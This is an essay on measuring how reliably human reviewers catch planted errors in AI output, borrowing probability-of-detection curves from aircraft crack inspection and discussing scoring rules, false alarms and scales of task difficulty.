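# Measuring how reliably human reviewers catch AI errors as tasks get harder

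## How aircraft inspection measures the chance of finding a crack

A detection curve gives the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Aircraft engineers call it a probability-of-detection (POD) curve. To measure it, they give inspectors parts with known cracks, record which cracks the inspectors report, and fit a curve to the results. The experiment is necessary because inspection depends partly on luck. An inspector who finds one 10 mm crack may miss the next, and anyone who relies on inspection needs to know how often that happens.

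The same kind of experiment can measure people who check the work of AI systems. The reviewer, who can reject or correct the AI's output, takes the inspector's place, and task difficulty replaces crack size. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that overseers can fail to notice wrong outputs, and that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Aircraft engineers had a similar worry about their inspectors some fifty years ago.

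### Why the largest missed crack matters

Metal structures under repeated load develop fatigue cracks, and a crack that reaches a critical length can break the part. The US Air Force manages this danger through a design approach called damage tolerance. As Berens and Hovey (1984) explain in *Flaw Detection Reliability Criteria*, engineers assume that every critical location already contains a flaw, then show that these flaws will not grow to a critical size during any period of operation.

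For a new aircraft, engineers start the calculation with the largest crack that manufacturing could have left behind. They predict how that crack will grow in the expected conditions of use, work out when it would become critical, and schedule an inspection at half that time. After the inspection, they repeat the calculation starting from the longest crack that could have gone undetected, as Berens and Hovey (1981) describe in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (NDE is non-destructive evaluation, the examination of a part without damaging it).

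Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors could miss a 5 mm crack and that it would take 4,000 flight hours to become critical. The next inspection is then due after half that time, 2,000 hours, even if the inspectors found nothing. If they could miss a 10 mm crack that would become critical in 1,000 hours, the interval shrinks to 500. A clean inspection report therefore supports only the claim that any remaining crack is probably shorter than a stated length, not that the part is sound. The inspection schedule depends on getting that length right.

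The US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), known to engineers as MIL-HDBK-1823A, defines the aim of a reliability trial as "to determine the largest crack the system can miss". It explicitly rejects the more natural aim of determining the smallest crack the system can find. The two lengths can be very different. An inspector with sharp eyes and a good instrument will sometimes find a tiny crack, but an inspection schedule based on that crack would be dangerous if the same inspector occasionally misses a long one.

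### "Have Cracks, Will Travel"

Engineers first measured the reliability of inspection by dividing the number of cracks found by the number present. This single figure was of little use because large cracks are much easier to find than small ones. Engineers then grouped the cracks by length and calculated the fraction found in each group. But narrow groups contain too few cracks to give reliable fractions, and wide groups hide the differences between lengths that the trial is meant to measure. Berens and Hovey describe tests on aluminium plates in which inspectors found every crack longer than 3.6 mm, yet the lower confidence bound on the detection rate fell to 5% at around 6 mm because that group contained only one crack.

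Between 1974 and 1978 the Air Force ran a much larger trial, known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Lockheed-Georgia Company staff took sections of retired aircraft and other fatigue-damaged structures to Air Force bases and depots, where the regular inspectors examined them with their standard equipment. The investigators then broke the structures open to confirm the cracks' locations and lengths. According to Berens and Hovey, the data cover about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Inspectors used two or three procedures on each crack, and as many as 107 inspectors examined the same crack.

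Because so many inspectors examined the same cracks, the trial's data could be used to estimate a separate chance of detection for each crack, which earlier trials could not do. These chances differed widely even between cracks of about the same length. Length is only correlated with detectability, which also depends on the crack's orientation, its location and the shape of the surrounding part. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, reports that the trial also showed that inspection at Air Force facilities needed to be more reliable.

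Cracks of the same length are not always equally easy to find, so Berens and Hovey defined the chance of finding a 10 mm crack as the average over all cracks of that length. In their example, cracks of one length come in five equally common types, which inspectors find 65%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time. The average is 80%, so an inspection has an 80% chance of finding a crack picked at random from this population, and the height of the detection curve at that length is 80%.

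The programme's original analysts drew their 95% confidence line around the scatter of individual cracks, and in one data set the line ran well below every observation. Berens and Hovey drew it around the average instead, using regression, the standard technique for fitting a line or curve through scattered points. They compared seven shapes of curve and chose one in which the log odds of detection rise in a straight line with the logarithm of crack length.

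The Department of Defense's 2009 handbook, which replaced a 2004 version, builds on this work. It is non-binding guidance for the armed services and their suppliers. Much of it concerns instruments and test pieces, but the Department also notes that in many applications the human inspector is the most significant variable in the process. It therefore considers a trial that uses only the best inspector unacceptable, and advises organisers to draw inspectors at random from everyone eligible to do the job.

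### Reading a detection curve

For each crack in a trial, the organisers can record one of two kinds of result. Hit/miss data record only whether the inspector reported the crack. Signal-response data record a graded reading, such as the voltage from an eddy-current probe, which senses how a crack disturbs an electric current in the metal. Engineers choose a threshold and count every reading above it as a hit. The detection curve then gives the chance that a crack of a given length produces a reading above the threshold. Graded readings contain more information than hits and misses, so engineers can generally use them to estimate the curve more precisely.

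The threshold also affects how often inspectors report a crack where there is none, which inspection engineers call a false call. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but also rejects more sound metal. An inspector who reported a crack everywhere would have a perfect detection rate and be useless, so a detection rate means little without the false call rate. The ideal detection curve is a step, at zero for every harmless blemish and 100% for every crack above the critical size, but real curves rise gradually.

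Engineers usually summarise the curve with one or two numbers. The 90% limit is the crack length at which the estimated chance of detection reaches 90%. Because a trial uses a limited number of cracks and inspectors, this estimate may be too short, so engineers also calculate the 90/95 limit, which is the 95% confidence bound on the 90% limit. For cracks, this bound is longer than the estimate. If engineers repeated the whole trial many times, the 90/95 limit would be longer than the true 90% length in 95% of the repeats.

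Berens and Hovey fitted a curve to one of the data sets from "Have Cracks, Will Travel". On that curve, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a crack about 2 mm long. The chance rises to about 80% at 10 mm, but reaches 90% only at 25.4 mm and 95% at 59.4 mm. Inspectors who find half of the 2 mm cracks would therefore still miss one in ten cracks that are an inch (25.4 mm) long.

Berens and Hovey showed a weakness of the 90/95 limit by treating the same curve as the truth and simulating trials on a computer. Half of the trials gave a 90/95 limit above 71 mm, a quarter gave one above 150 mm, and a tenth gave one above 380 mm, although the inspection's true 90% length was 25.4 mm. The curve is almost flat near its top, so a small error in its height causes a large error in the length at which it crosses 90%. The errors were mostly on the safe side, but nobody running a single real trial could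 have known how large the error was. Berens and Hovey concluded that such single numbers were of limited practical use.

AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* describes the choice of 90 and 95 as rather arbitrary. It explains that nobody has a real interest in a crack that inspectors find only 90% of the time, but a higher standard would have required much larger trials. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) reports that engineers still consider the convention best practice.

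A detection curve is also not enough to work out how many dangerous cracks get through, because that depends on how many there were to begin with. Berens and Hovey compared two imaginary fleets that had the same inspection and differed only in their cracks. A random inspection had a 2% chance of leaving behind a crack longer than 25 mm when the median crack was 25.4 mm long, but almost no chance when the median was half that.

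### Replacing cracks with errors in AI output

The method carries over to AI output once each part of the trial has a counterpart.

| Aircraft inspection | Review of AI output |
|---|---|
| A part, cracked or uncracked | An item: one piece of AI output, flawed or sound |
| A known crack | A planted error: one that the organisers put into the item on purpose, so that they know where it is |
| Crack length | Difficulty of the task |
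| Inspector, with instrument and procedure | Reviewer, with tools, instructions and a time limit |
| Hit | Catch: the reviewer meets a scoring rule fixed in advance |
| False call | False alarm: the reviewer reports a sound item as flawed |

The engineers' curve rises because longer cracks are easier to find, but the reviewers' curve falls because errors are harder to find in harder tasks. The 90% limit is therefore the highest difficulty at which reviewers have an estimated 90% chance or better of catching an error. The more cautious 90/95 limit is set at a lower difficulty.

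An invented example makes this concrete. Let difficulty be the number of minutes that an expert needs to check an item in full, on a doubling scale from 1 to 64, and let x be the base-2 logarithm of those minutes. Suppose that the true chance of a catch is 1/(1+exp(−(5 − 1.2x))). The reviewers then perform as follows:

| Minutes for a full expert check | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
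| Chance of a catch | 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 55% | 27% | 10% |

The curve crosses 90% at almost exactly 5 minutes. In a real trial, the organisers would not know the true curve, and their 90/95 limit would usually fall below 5 minutes, by a margin that depends on the size of the trial.

The handbook's warning about the right aim also applies here, but in reverse. The errors that matter most for safety are the easiest ones that reviewers still miss with some regularity. These reviewers catch one in ten errors in items that take an expert over an hour to check. A company could present those catches as evidence that its reviewers can handle very hard material, but they don't show which easier errors get missed. Beyond the 90/95 limit, a damage-tolerant approach would be to assume that an approved item may well contain an error, and to use the item in a way that keeps the error from doing serious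 harm.

The analogy is weaker in some respects than the table suggests. Anyone with a microscope can measure a crack's length, but the organisers have to define difficulty, and a poor definition will give a curve that predicts little. Engineers can also predict how fast a crack will grow, which makes a second inspection worth scheduling. An error in a medical summary or a piece of software has no comparable growth rate and may do its damage the first time someone acts on it, so there is no obvious equivalent to the way damage tolerance sets the interval between inspections.

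False alarms may also matter more in AI review than in crack inspection. Bismut and Straub recount that early work on cracks largely set false alarms aside, on the view that an unnecessary repair can only make the structure safer. But a reviewer who "corrects" a sound item can make it wrong. Gaube and colleagues list this among the risks of oversight, which can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

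### Who has asked for such measurements, and what exists

Researchers on human oversight have been moving towards this kind of test. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and proposes studying this with signal detection theory, which dates from 1940s work on telling real signals from noise in a receiver. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell flawed output from sound, from their response bias, meaning how readily they report an error on given evidence. A reviewer who rejects half of all items at random will catch about half of the errors, so the share of errors caught doesn't measure sensitivity by itself. The paper also extends the idea to unfair outputs, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness for scoring the reviewers.

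Bismut and Straub show that signal detection theory and the detection curve can both come from one underlying model, in which flaws of different sizes produce signals of different strengths and the inspector acts on signals above a threshold. The usual signal-detection summary plots detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. Because it combines flaws of many sizes, it holds strictly only for the mix of flaws in the trial. This is a serious limitation for AI review, because a respectable average may combine excellent performance on easy tasks with very poor performance on hard ones, which a detection curve would show separately.

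A second call comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project sets out research problems for the field. AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes systematic human error in its agenda and starts from a case in which the AI model has more information about the task than the people judging its output. It assumes that the output's true quality is knowable in principle even when the judges cannot see it, as is also the case when an error has been planted. Its questions include whether people judge better with more time to reflect and whether pooling several people's ratings improves judgements. It also calls for trials of human auditors who look for rare failures in output that is nearly all fine. Attention is hard to sustain in such work, as it is for an aircraft inspector who examines hundreds of sound bolt holes.

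No published study found so far fits a full detection curve, with a 90% limit and a confidence bound, to people reviewing AI output, though one may exist. The closest work found is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which compared several families of language models across levels of difficulty. Tasks that are easy for people tended to be easy for the models too, but the researchers found no region of low difficulty where either the models made no errors or people could spot them. In an AlphaGalileo press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that supervision by users is not the solution.

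This finding suggests that the detection curve has a ceiling below 100%, even for the easiest errors. If so, the invented curve above starts too high, at 99%. But the models in that study are long out of date, and reviewers today may meet different kinds of errors.

Other human studies cover much less of the range of difficulty. In *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026), 19 undergraduates judged model answers to mathematics questions, each rating 16 items from a pool of 40 questions. The questions came from two neighbouring levels of difficulty, too narrow a span to show where performance drops. The study was meant to test whether AI judges could stand in for human ones.

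Some of the most relevant recent experiments use AI reviewers instead of human ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory and planted errors to AI overseers, to tell whether a change in an overseer's accuracy comes from being better at recognizing errors or from being quicker to flag them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closer to a detection curve, because it measures how the detection rate changes with the effort allowed for checking while the task stays fixed. An AI reviewer received drafts of financial figures with planted errors and could look up only a limited number of figures in the original company filings. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, on 25 defective drafts at each setting. The paper cautions that these results imply nothing directly about people.

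## Deciding what counts as a caught error

Organisers have to write down what they want to demonstrate before they plant any errors. A claim like "Our reviewers catch 90% of errors" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify who the reviewers are, what they check, or what they must do for an error to count as caught. Each of these choices can change the measured rate by tens of percentage points.

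### The arrangement under test

A detection rate describes people working under particular conditions. Inspection engineers therefore test a "system", which the Department of Defense defines as an ensemble that can include hardware, software, materials and procedures. Before a trial, the contractor determines the system's operating limits and lists the factors that cause most of the variation in its results. The record must identify the specific system so that anyone applying the results to a similar one can see where the two differ.

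For AI review, the record should state which reviewers took part, what tools and AI help they had, how long they could spend on each item and what instructions they received. It should also name the model and version that produced the output. A new version may make different kinds of errors, and reviewers who are good at spotting the old kind may miss them.

The organisers must also decide where the process being tested begins. In penetrant inspection, a fluorescent liquid seeps into cracks and makes them visible. The Department of Defense lets organisers test either the whole process or only the reading of parts that someone else has already treated. Similarly, a trial of AI review can give reviewers finished output or let them write the prompt and question the model themselves. Results from one arrangement may not hold for the other.

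Instructions alone can greatly change how many errors reviewers catch. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) had five radiologists read the same 200 mammogram cases three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the cases contained cancer. In the first session, the radiologists could mark as many cases as they liked for further tests. The median radiologist caught 80% of the cancers and correctly cleared 81% of the healthy cases. In the last session, they could mark only 20 cases, which was still enough to include every cancer. Median detection fell to 55%, while the median share of healthy cases cleared rose to 95%.

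The sessions always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. But most of the change probably came from how readily the radiologists flagged problems. A claim about detection therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

### From suspicion to a stopped error

Suppose an AI-written summary of a patient's record gives a dose of 50 mg where the record has 5 mg. The organisers could require any of the following before they count the error as caught:

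| Scoring rule | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Report that something in the summary seems wrong |
| Location | Mark the sentence that contains the dose |
| Explanation | State that the dose contradicts the record |
| Correction | Change 50 mg to 5 mg |
| Stopping the output | Keep the 50 mg version from reaching the ward |

The rules become stricter down the table, although the last is partly separate from the others because a reviewer can stop a summary on a vague suspicion, or may let it through despite knowing exactly what is wrong. Inspection engineers also separate noticing from rejecting. The Department of Defense counts a positive response as a detection even if it is not grounds for rejecting the part.

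Requiring reviewers to locate an error can lower the measured catch rate considerably. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors to check clinical notes, some of which contained one planted medical error. The doctors had to say whether each note contained an error, identify the sentence and write a correction. When the error concerned the next step in a patient's care, one doctor flagged 83% of the notes but identified the right sentence in only 60%. For the other doctor, the figures were 69% and 63%. On notes from real hospital records, the researchers' accuracy measure also included notes without errors. Requiring the right sentence lowered the first doctor's accuracy from 76% to 42%, but the second's only from 77% to 71%. Because these gaps vary so much, nobody can convert a rate measured under one rule into a rate under another.

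Corrections are harder to score. Ben Abacha and colleagues used software that compared each correction with the wording of a reference answer. In one case the reference named Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an immune disorder, and a doctor wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, which is another name for the same disease. Someone who knows the subject would accept both. For code, organisers can run the corrected program on cases that the original got wrong.

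Reviewers may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos and then showed them an AI judge's scores for the same videos. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. The experts disagreed with the altered scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with an altered score, compared with 17% of cases with a correct one. This is only loosely similar to correcting an AI's output, because the experts could change only their own ratings, and an expert who had disagreed with the AI from the start had no reason to do so.

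A stricter scoring rule can be a worse measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues also scored their first session by whether the radiologists had marked every visible lesion, and the median rate fell from 80% to 64%. One radiologist's rate fell from 75% to 36%, largely because they tended to mark a cancer on only one of the two X-ray views. In a clinic, one mark is enough to call the patient back, so the strict rule partly measured how carefully the radiologist followed the marking instructions.

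Organisers should choose the rule based on what happens after the review. Locating the error may be enough if a specialist rechecks every summary that a reviewer reports. But if the reviewer's version goes straight to the ward, the reviewer has to correct the error to protect the patient.

### Catches that are lucky guesses

Reviewers sometimes correctly report that a piece of work contains an error without having found that error. One note in the *MEDEC* study described a woman with fatigue and heartburn. The planted error was that her doctors tested her stool for blood instead of referring her for an endoscopy. One reviewing doctor reported the note as flawed because it lacked a follow-up to an earlier cervical biopsy. Under the suspicion rule this counts as a catch, although the doctor missed the planted error. The doctor's criticism may have been fair, so organisers also need a procedure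 for judging reports of errors they did not plant.

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, tackled the problem of lucky guesses by imagining an observer who never detects a mass without also knowing where it is. Any catch that this observer makes in the wrong place must be a guess. The same idea gives a simple correction. Suppose reviewers really see a share p of the errors. When they see nothing, they still report an error at their false alarm rate, f. Under the suspicion rule, the measured catch rate h is then

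h = p + f(1 − p), which gives p = (h − f)/(1 − f).

If reviewers report 60% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones, they have seen the error in only 50% of the flawed items and reported another 10% by luck. This calculation assumes that when reviewers miss an error, they are as likely to report the item as they would be if it were sound.

The invented detection curve from the previous section shows where guesses distort the measured catch rate most. The second row below gives the true chance of a catch, and the third gives the rate that organisers would measure under the suspicion rule if the false alarm rate were 20%.

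| Minutes for a full expert check | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error really seen | 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Item reported as flawed | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 64% | 42% | 28% |

Guessing barely changes the measured catch rate on easy items but nearly triples it on the hardest. It also raises the 90% limit from 5.0 to 5.8 minutes. The measured rate never drops below 20%, even when items are so hard that reviewers see no errors at all.

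Requiring a location removes most of this luck, but the organisers must decide how exact the location has to be. Carrigan and colleagues showed mammograms to 12 experienced readers for a quarter of a second or a full second, then asked them to click where they had seen a mass. The hardest images were of dense breast tissue, shown for the shorter time. When readers correctly reported a mass in these images, they clicked on it 10.8% of the time. Accepting clicks within a margin around the mass raised this to 20.4%, but it also raised the chance of accepting a random click, measured across all the images, from 4.4% to 9.1%.

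Organisers who test reviewers on text face the same choice. If they count an error as caught when the reviewer picks the right paragraph of a four-paragraph summary, a random guess will succeed a quarter of the time. They should also limit how many places a reviewer can mark, because someone who underlines every sentence will always include the one with the error.

### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

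Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed people's checking closely enough to show at what point people missed an error. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom had realised only afterwards that they had accepted output without checking it properly. They then asked 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge to each complete six short programming tasks using an AI agent that wrote the code.

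In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

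The researchers used a correction rule, under which participants had to find and repair the silent defect. They did so in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate varied widely between the six defects:

| Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Drops people who attend more than one class from some class lists | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Keeps a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
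| Keeps the first waiting-list request it meets instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The researchers found no link between experience with AI agents and success in resolving these defects.

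Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so the level of confidence would be a weak indicator of whether they had resolved it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

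Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Participants who found a defect also had to spend time repairing it, so this difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished successes from failures.

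The researchers also recorded how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 (92%) |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 (56%) |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 (49%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 (42%) |
| Repaired it | 26 (37%) |

Participants repaired two more defects without such a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. They most often missed a defect because they ran a check that didn't test for it. In the refund task, a participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its own code, and learn nothing about the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have come to zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants saw the revealing evidence but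 did not understand what it meant.

The same 71 cases give a rate of 92% if organisers count any extra checking as oversight, and 39% if they count only repairs. Organisers who choose the rule after seeing the results can report almost any figure in between.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks led them to the defect more often. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. A rate measured on people who have just learned of their mistakes may overstate the rate for reviewers who never get such feedback.

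A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, though only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. These counts add up to 13 resolved defects, but the paper's overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure, 40% of 35, implies 14. If the extra one belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double to 18%. The effect is worth testing again, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to plan a review process around it.

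The overall rate of 39% is also uncertain. If the 71 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 51%. The real uncertainty is larger, because nearly every participant contributed two cases and all the cases involved the same six defects. The difference between defects is more certain, because the intervals for the hardest and easiest (roughly 0–38% and 43–95%) do not overlap even with 12 cases each. A different six defects could therefore have given a very different average.

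Dissanayake and colleagues did not place the tasks on a scale of difficulty, so their results cannot be used to draw a detection curve. They also do not report a false alarm rate for the tasks with correct code. Their study is good evidence that people can check an AI's work, miss a defect and remain confident, but a software company cannot use it to estimate what share of defects its own reviewers will miss.

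### A claim written out in full

A testable claim specifies all these choices before the trial begins. The invented example below is for a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Ward doctors with at least two years' experience, drawn at random from everyone who does this work |
| Working conditions | Full access to the patient's record, no AI help, the hospital's usual written instructions, at most 15 minutes per item |
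| Items | Discharge summaries written by one named version of one model, each needing up to 4 minutes for a full expert check |
| Errors | One statement per flawed summary that contradicts the patient's record |
| Scoring rule | The reviewer marks the sentence with the error and gives the correct fact, marking no more than two sentences in all |
| Detection rate | At least 90% at every difficulty up to 4 minutes |
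| Confidence | 95% |
| Permitted false alarm rate | Reviewers report no more than 10% of sound summaries as flawed |

The detection rate and the confidence level follow the aircraft convention. A hospital should instead derive the rate it needs from the harm a missed error could do. On the invented curve, reviewers catch 93% of errors at 4 minutes, so the detection part of the claim is true. The trial supports it only if the 90/95 limit is at least 4 minutes, which a small trial could easily fail to show. The hospital must also meet the false alarm limit. If it adopts a new version of the model or gives the doctors an AI checking tool, it will need new evidence for the claim.

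## Choosing a scale of difficulty

In the previous section, the hospital claimed a 90% detection rate at every difficulty up to 4 minutes. The claim's meaning depends on what those minutes measure, so the organisers must build a scale of difficulty before they can draw a curve.

The scale must not depend on the test reviewers' own results. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching any given error in a test, so all the errors are equally hard. By luck alone, about a sixth of the errors will be caught by three reviewers or fewer, and another sixth by seven or more. If the organisers then label the rarely caught errors "hard" and the often caught ones "easy", the catch rate will appear to fall steeply with difficulty.

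An organisation that uses difficulty to decide which items go to human reviewers also needs to know each item's difficulty before the review. The chance that a reviewer catches an error should fall steadily as difficulty rises. If it falls, recovers and falls again, the curve may cross 90% several times, in which case the 90% limit has no clear meaning.

Finally, the test items should span the range of difficulty over which reviewers' detection rate falls, and they should include tasks as hard as the hardest ones reviewers meet in their normal work. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* similarly recommends using cracks of known sizes that span the whole range over which the detection rate rises.

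### Hard tasks and subtle errors

How hard a task is to check and how conspicuous an error is are different things, although both affect the chance of a catch. These invented errors in hospital summaries show all four combinations:

| | Conspicuous error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check:** summary of one blood test | Potassium of 41 where the laboratory reported 4.1 | "Normal" for a value just above the normal range |
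| **Hard to check:** summary of a two-month stay | A male patient's summary mentions his pregnancy | A drug's stop date is one day too early |

An expert might need an hour to check the long summary in full, but almost any reader would notice the pregnancy.

A hospital can't use the size of an error to decide which summaries its doctors should review, because nobody knows how big an error is until someone has found it. This is a reason not to put error size on the horizontal axis, even though crack length resembles error size more than it resembles task difficulty. Inspectors don't know a crack's length in advance either, but engineers can use the length to calculate how dangerous a missed crack would be. The size of an AI error is a less reliable guide to harm, since a misplaced decimal point can kill a patient and a glaring spelling mistake usually harms nobody.

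The organisers still have to control error size. If they find it easier to plant glaring errors in long, complicated items, reviewers will seem better at hard tasks than they are. The organisers should use the same mix of glaring and subtle errors at every level of difficulty, or record each error's size and draw a separate curve for each size.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) varies how hard it is to see the person an AI missed while keeping the type of scene roughly constant. Participants saw image sequences of railway scenes in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. The sequences came in groups of three with a common theme, such as someone lying on the tracks. For each participant, one sequence in a group had perfect highlights, one left out a person who was hard to see, and one left out a person in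 plain sight. Participants rated the AI's performance, so the study doesn't measure how often people notice a miss.

Müller points out that "hard to see" was only a comparison within the same scene. A half-hidden person in one scene may be easier to spot than an unobstructed person in another. Organisers who grade planted errors as conspicuous or subtle will have the same problem if they compare each error only with the rest of its own item.

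### Detection by size of error

Of the studies discussed here, the EduPanel experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closest to a detection curve for error size. Each item was one AI score, from 1 to 5, for one aspect of a teaching video, such as its pacing or factual accuracy. The experts first scored the videos themselves, then read the AI's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that anyone had altered its scores.

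The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores and later excluded eight as invalid, for instance because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores within one point of a reference score.

They counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch if the score had been altered and as a false alarm if it was correct. False alarms happened 10% of the time. The last column below is corrected for lucky guesses, as described in the previous section.

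| Size of the planted error | Caught | Caught, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 21% |
| 3 points | 41% | 34% |
| 4 points | 55% | 50% |

The researchers also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on where they drew the line between agreement and disagreement. This was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is used in signal detection theory to plot catches against false alarms. The area was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.80), which means that a randomly chosen altered score has a 77% chance of receiving a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

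The experts seldom revised their own ratings. When the AI's score had been altered, 17% of the revisions they made moved towards the planted error.

As with cracks, detection rises with size. But the experts still missed 45% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale, so this experiment has no 90% limit. Part of the reason may be that the right answer was itself uncertain. The experts' own first scores agreed only moderately (0.38 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a two-point error can look like a difference of opinion.

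The experiment also doesn't fully isolate error size. An error of four points is possible only if the AI originally gave the lowest or highest score, so the largest errors were in scores for videos that were unusually bad or good in some respect. Experts also caught more of the inflated scores (51%) than of the lowered ones (40%). Dong and colleagues did not measure how hard each score was to check, so their results can't be used to decide which videos need more than one expert's review.

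### Expert time as a scale

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, rates the difficulty of tasks for AI agents by how long the same tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals make timed attempts at most of the tasks, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of 4 and 16 minutes, for example, is 8 minutes, which is twice 4 and half of 16.

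METR then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the log odds of success, which fall by β each time the human time doubles. Berens and Hovey chose the same form for cracks, except that their odds rise with crack length. The invented detection curve also has this form, with α = 5 and β = 1.2, so each doubling of the checking time divides the odds of a catch by about 3.3. METR's main result for each AI is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. On the invented curve, that point lies at 18 minutes.

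METR measures how long people take to do a task, but a difficulty scale for reviewers should measure how long people take to check one. The two times can differ greatly. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while a one-sentence legal opinion may take seconds to read and hours to verify.

Human time is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the reviewers under test, but it is noisy. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR had no usable timing, staff estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The people timed may also be systematically fast or slow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either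 direction. A 90% limit of 5 minutes on a scale based on slow experts' times might therefore be close to 2 minutes on one based on fast experts' times. The organisers need to record who was timed and under what conditions.

A scale based on expert completion times also needs a rule for experts who fail. METR's averages leave out unsuccessful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. In a review test, counting the time of an expert who finishes quickly but overlooks half of the statements would make the item look too easy.

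METR's scale has also reached its limit. Version 1.1 of its task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR still scores difficulty by human time but has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, AI models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged whether the evaluations were useful. It is hard to say what a full check of such work would involve, or at what point to stop timing an expert.

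### Length and number of steps

Page counts and numbers of steps are easy to collect, and an organisation knows them before anyone reviews the item. But they are a poor guide to how much thought each page or step requires. The six programming tasks in the previous section were all short, yet the share of participants who resolved the silent defect ranged from 8% to 75%.

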